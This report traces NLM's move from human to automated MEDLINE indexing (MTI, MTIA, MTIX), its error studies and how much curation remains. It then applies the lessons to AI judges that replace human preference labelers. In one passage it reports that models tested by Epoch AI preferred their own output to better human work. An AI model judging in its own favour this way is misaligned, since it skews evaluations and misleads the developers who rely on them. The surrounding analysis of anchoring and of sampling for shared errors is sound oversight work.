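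MEDLINE indexers consulted the Medical Text Indexer (MTI) for 15.75 percent of articles in 2002 and 62.44 percent in 2014. Contract indexers earned a fee per article, so they had little reason to consult MTI if it slowed them down, and some experienced indexers did work faster without it. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, a review by Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), reports that newer indexers seemed to rely on it heavily.

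In 2011 the library began using MTI's headings as the first draft for 14 journals where MTI performed well, and an indexer then added missing headings and removed wrong ones. The group had grown to 230 journals by 2014. MTI's main headings in these journals matched the finished records at 48.89 percent on Hooper's measure, almost the same as the 48.2 percent that Funk and Reid had found between two people. Across all journals the match was 35.17 percent.

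The 48.89 percent score is weak evidence that MTI had become as good as a second indexer. The library had picked the journals because MTI did well in them, and the indexers there started from MTI's draft, so the score partly measures how much of the draft they kept. If MTI and an indexer each list ten headings, a score of 35.17 percent means they share about 5.2, and 48.89 percent means about 6.6. The whole difference could come from the indexer keeping one or two headings they would not have chosen unaided.

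A person and a machine with equal agreement scores can also make different kinds of errors. In one of Mork and colleagues' examples, the abstract mentioned only rats, while the full text specified male Sprague-Dawley rats. An indexer would assign three headings, but MTI could find only one of them. People sometimes overlook a check tag, and a second person will often catch it. MTI would miss the tag on nearly every article whose abstract left out the detail, and running it again would not help.

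A fairer comparison needs records that people indexed without MTI's influence. *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing* (Chen, Bullard and Giustini, 2023) used 20 records from 2000, before MTI's suggestions began. Six had both the MALE and FEMALE check tags, and in all six a public version of MTI ranked MALE higher, by an average of 25.5 places. For a nursing paper on genetic counseling, the human indexer had used 13 headings, while MTI suggested 4 and omitted nursing ethics. Twenty records are too few to estimate error rates, but they show biases that would not be visible in a single agreement score.

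### Full automation

The library automated because it could not keep up. According to the National Library of Medicine (2024), the backlog had peaked at over 850,000 records, and articles typically waited one to three months for headings. *Filtering failure* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2025) traces the spread of automated indexing from 8 journals in 2019 to 40 percent of journals in 2021 and all of them by April 2022. The wait fell to a day. At first people scanned every automated record, but the library had limited these checks to selected groups of articles by the time the NLM Technical Bulletin published *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021).

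MTIA, the version that took over, still relied mainly on a dictionary and hand-written rules. Its F-measure against human indexing was 58 percent, no higher than MTI's in 2014. The library had tuned it to avoid wrong headings, so its precision was 74 percent but its recall only 49 percent (it missed about half of the headings people had assigned).

In April 2024 the library replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network that learned from earlier records. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) gives its F-measure as 74 percent. Because Rolling's measure is the same as the F-measure, this converts to Hooper's measure:

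$$H = \frac{R}{2 - R} = \frac{0.74}{1.26} = 0.59$$

The same conversion turns MTI's 2014 F-measure into 40.9 percent, which matches the 40.85 percent that Mork and colleagues published, so the conversion is reliable here. Two indexers agreed 55.4 percent of the time in 1983, with check tags included. MTIX therefore agrees with an indexer about as well as a second indexer did, although its score also covers publication types, one of its best categories.

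MTIX does best where human indexers were consistent. The National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024) reports stronger results for organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy than for psychology, sociology, policy and methods. Funk and Reid found much the same division between consistently and inconsistently indexed articles in 1983. The library attributes the stronger results to indexers using terms for clearly defined things in the same way, which gave the network a clear pattern to learn. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, since, as Smalheiser and colleagues point out, even a perfect program would not score 100 percent against flawed human records.

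A program can also score well by repeating human mistakes. An adaptive clinical trial is one whose design can change while it runs. Smalheiser and colleagues found that 46.7 percent of articles labeled as adaptive clinical trials did not use that design. Many reported one simpler part of a larger adaptive trial. A program that reproduced those labels exactly would get a perfect score, even though it would be wrong about almost half the articles it labeled as adaptive trials.

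Because of automation, the library also no longer produces the many hand-indexed articles MTIX needs to learn a new heading, so it planned to handle new headings with word-matching rules like MTIA's. Even changes to existing terms take time. In early 2026, the NLM Technical Bulletin warned that MTIX would keep assigning some 2025 headings for two to three months while the library retrained it.

### What the programs got wrong

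Amar-Zifkin and colleagues documented concepts that the MTIA program missed. They found some kind of deficiency in 47 percent of the records they assessed. One article about flu vaccination after cardiovascular events in Canada had no headings that mentioned cardiovascular disease.

Askin and colleagues studied a filter that researchers use to discard animal studies. It removes records that have an animal heading but not the heading HUMANS. Of the removed records that MTIA had indexed automatically, 4.2 percent were human studies, compared with 2.2 percent of those that people had indexed. For clinical randomized trials, the rate of wrongful removal was nearly seven times as high for MTIA records as for human-indexed ones. Some of the wrongly removed records had abstracts that only mentioned earlier animal research, and a few had abstracts that described participants clicking a computer mouse.

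The follow-up, *Still a filtering failure?* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2026), found that only 1.1 percent of the MTIX records the filter removed were human studies. MTIX did better than the human indexers on this task.

Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, checked all 1,705 automatically indexed records with the heading for apple trees, MALUS. In 135 of them, the article was not about apples. Most of these articles used a figure of speech, such as "a bad apple", and 23 referred to the company Apple. Wilson found that all 82 MTIX records were correct, although Giustini and colleagues attribute the errors to MTIX. If MTIX had made this mistake 5 percent of the time, the rate among records published in 2023, the chance of finding no errors in 82 records would have been about 1.5 percent.

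| Study | Indexed by | Records checked | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amar-Zifkin and colleagues | MTIA | 711 | 43.2% lacked a significant concept |
| Askin and colleagues, 2025 | People | 2,517 removed by the filter | 2.2% were human studies |
| Askin and colleagues, 2025 | MTIA | 4,865 removed by the filter | 4.2% were human studies |
| Askin and colleagues, 2026 | MTIX | 2,285 removed by the filter | 1.1% were human studies |
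| Wilson | Earlier programs | 1,623 with the apple heading | 8.3% were not about apples |
| Wilson | MTIX | 82 with the apple heading | None |

The results for MTIX are encouraging but narrow. Wilson looked only at records that had the heading and so could not find articles on apples that lacked it. Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026), in *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine’s Medical Text Indexer*, describe a test of whether MTIX captures articles' main concepts but had no results to report in June 2026.

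The library's own review suggests that MTIX's main weakness is leaving out terms it should include. Indexers with access to the full text examined 185 articles where MTIX's headings differed from the original human ones. They judged only 12 percent of MTIX's extra terms to be wrong, and almost two-thirds to be as good as the original indexing or better. Almost two-thirds of the terms MTIX left out were real omissions. Counting the acceptable differences as correct raised precision from 72 to 88 percent but recall only from 67 to 69 percent.

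These adjusted figures may overstate MTIX's performance. Reviewers judged terms they were shown, and indexers accept many terms they would not have chosen. The reviewers also saw only the terms on which MTIX and the original indexer differed. A wrong heading that both had assigned counted as correct, and a topic that both had missed was not counted.

### How much people still check

The library said in 2024 that people would review about a third of automatically indexed articles. *Characterizing curation* (Garlock and Amar-Zifkin, 2026) tracked all 25,439 records added over five days to PubMed, the larger database that contains MEDLINE. Curators later reviewed 1,084 of them, changing headings in 23 percent, and people indexed another 110 from scratch. Wilson says MEDLINE grew by over 912,000 records in 2024, or about 12,500 every five days. The 1,194 records would therefore be roughly a tenth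 of the new MEDLINE records, not a third. The count could be too low if curators had finished some records before the first download or reached others after the last one.

A reviewed record may still be missing headings. Askin and colleagues cite a message on a librarians' mailing list saying that curators should leave a term in place unless they are sure it is wrong, and that they generally don't add missing headings outside a narrow set. This rule saves time but does little to correct omissions. It also means that the 77 percent of reviewed records that curators left unchanged don't confirm that MTIX was right.

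### Human agreement as a benchmark for AI judges

AI judges replace preference labelers much as MTIX replaced indexers. Researchers often evaluate these judges the same way, by checking whether a judge agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. In *ResearchQA*'s best case, an AI judge fell 9.6 percentage points short of that standard.

Even a judge that meets the standard may have serious faults. Take labelers who each independently pick the better response 84 percent of the time, and so agree on 73 percent of pairs. Three possible AI judges would compare with them as follows:

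| AI judge | Accuracy | Agreement with one person | Accuracy of a vote among five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Makes random mistakes on 16% of pairs | 84% | 73% | 97% |
| Always wrong on one kind of pair, 16% of the total | 84% | 73% | 84% |

The last two judges both match the human benchmark, so the agreement score doesn't distinguish them. But running a judge five times removes most of its random mistakes and none of its systematic ones. A perfect judge would appear wrong on 16 percent of pairs.

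When people and the AI judge share a weakness, agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose confident falsehoods fool all the people and the judge on a tenth of the pairs, and they make independent mistakes on the rest as before. Agreement between the judge and a person rises from 73 to 76 percent, while the accuracy of both drops from 84 to 76 percent. Shared weaknesses are plausible because a model trained on human preferences can pick up labelers' habits.

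AI judges can also have biases that people don't share. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from the group's own work. The models preferred their own output to better human work, even though none of them met the standard the group expects of its employees.

This is a serious problem if a developer uses a model to compare the model's own work with a person's. Suppose people would prefer the human version in 70 of 100 pairs. If the model wrongly picks its own version in a third of those 70, the human version wins only 47 and the model's version comes out ahead. Judging 10,000 pairs would make the wrong result look more certain. A model from another company might not have this bias, but two AI judges can still share others, such as a preference for long answers.

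When Epoch AI graded the models' work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

### When labelers see the AI's answer first

A developer might show labelers an AI verdict to confirm or correct, hoping to combine the strengths of both, but this risks anchoring, where labelers stay too close to the suggestion. Suppose the AI and the labelers are each right 84 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, but on a random 40 percent of pairs the labelers copy the AI's verdict without checking it.

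| | No suggestion shown | 40% of verdicts copied |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers' average accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement between two labelers | 73% | 77% |
| Agreement between a labeler and the AI | 73% | 84% |
| Labelers' accuracy where the AI is wrong | 84% | 50% |

Agreement improves and average accuracy stays the same, so those figures alone would not show a developer the harm. Labelers now do no better than a coin toss on the pairs the AI gets wrong, where the developer most needs them, and taking a majority vote among them no longer helps much.

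Direct evidence on anchoring among labelers is limited. Giustini and colleagues report that indexers used 70 to 80 percent of MTI's top ten suggestions, but the indexers would surely have chosen many of those headings anyway. Labelers in *SalamahBench* saw a proposed category, and there was no comparison group choosing one unaided. *More Isn't Always Better* comes closer, with evidence of pressure to conform to AI advice. To measure the effect on preference labels, a developer could hide the suggestion from a random half of the labelers and include some suggestions known to be wrong.

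### Finding errors that people and machines share

Sending people only the items on which AI judges disagree uses labelers' time efficiently, but it misses errors that all the judges share. People also need to check a random sample of the items on which the judges agree.

Labelers should record their own answer before they see the AI's, as the librarians in Amar-Zifkin and colleagues' study did. This makes it easier to notice what the AI left out. Smalheiser and colleagues recommend new test sets in which two people label each article independently from written definitions and a third settles their differences. For preference labels, the third person should settle only questions of fact or policy.

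Even independent labels are not enough if people miss the same errors as the AI. The people checking need information the AI lacked, or at least more time. An indexer with the full text can see that the rats in a study were male, and a labeler with an hour to consult sources can find a false claim that both the AI and a hurried labeler missed.

The sample also has to be large enough. If a shared error affects 1 percent of items, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. The developer should draw a new sample whenever the policy or the AI judge changes, because labels made before a rule existed can't reveal mistakes about that rule.
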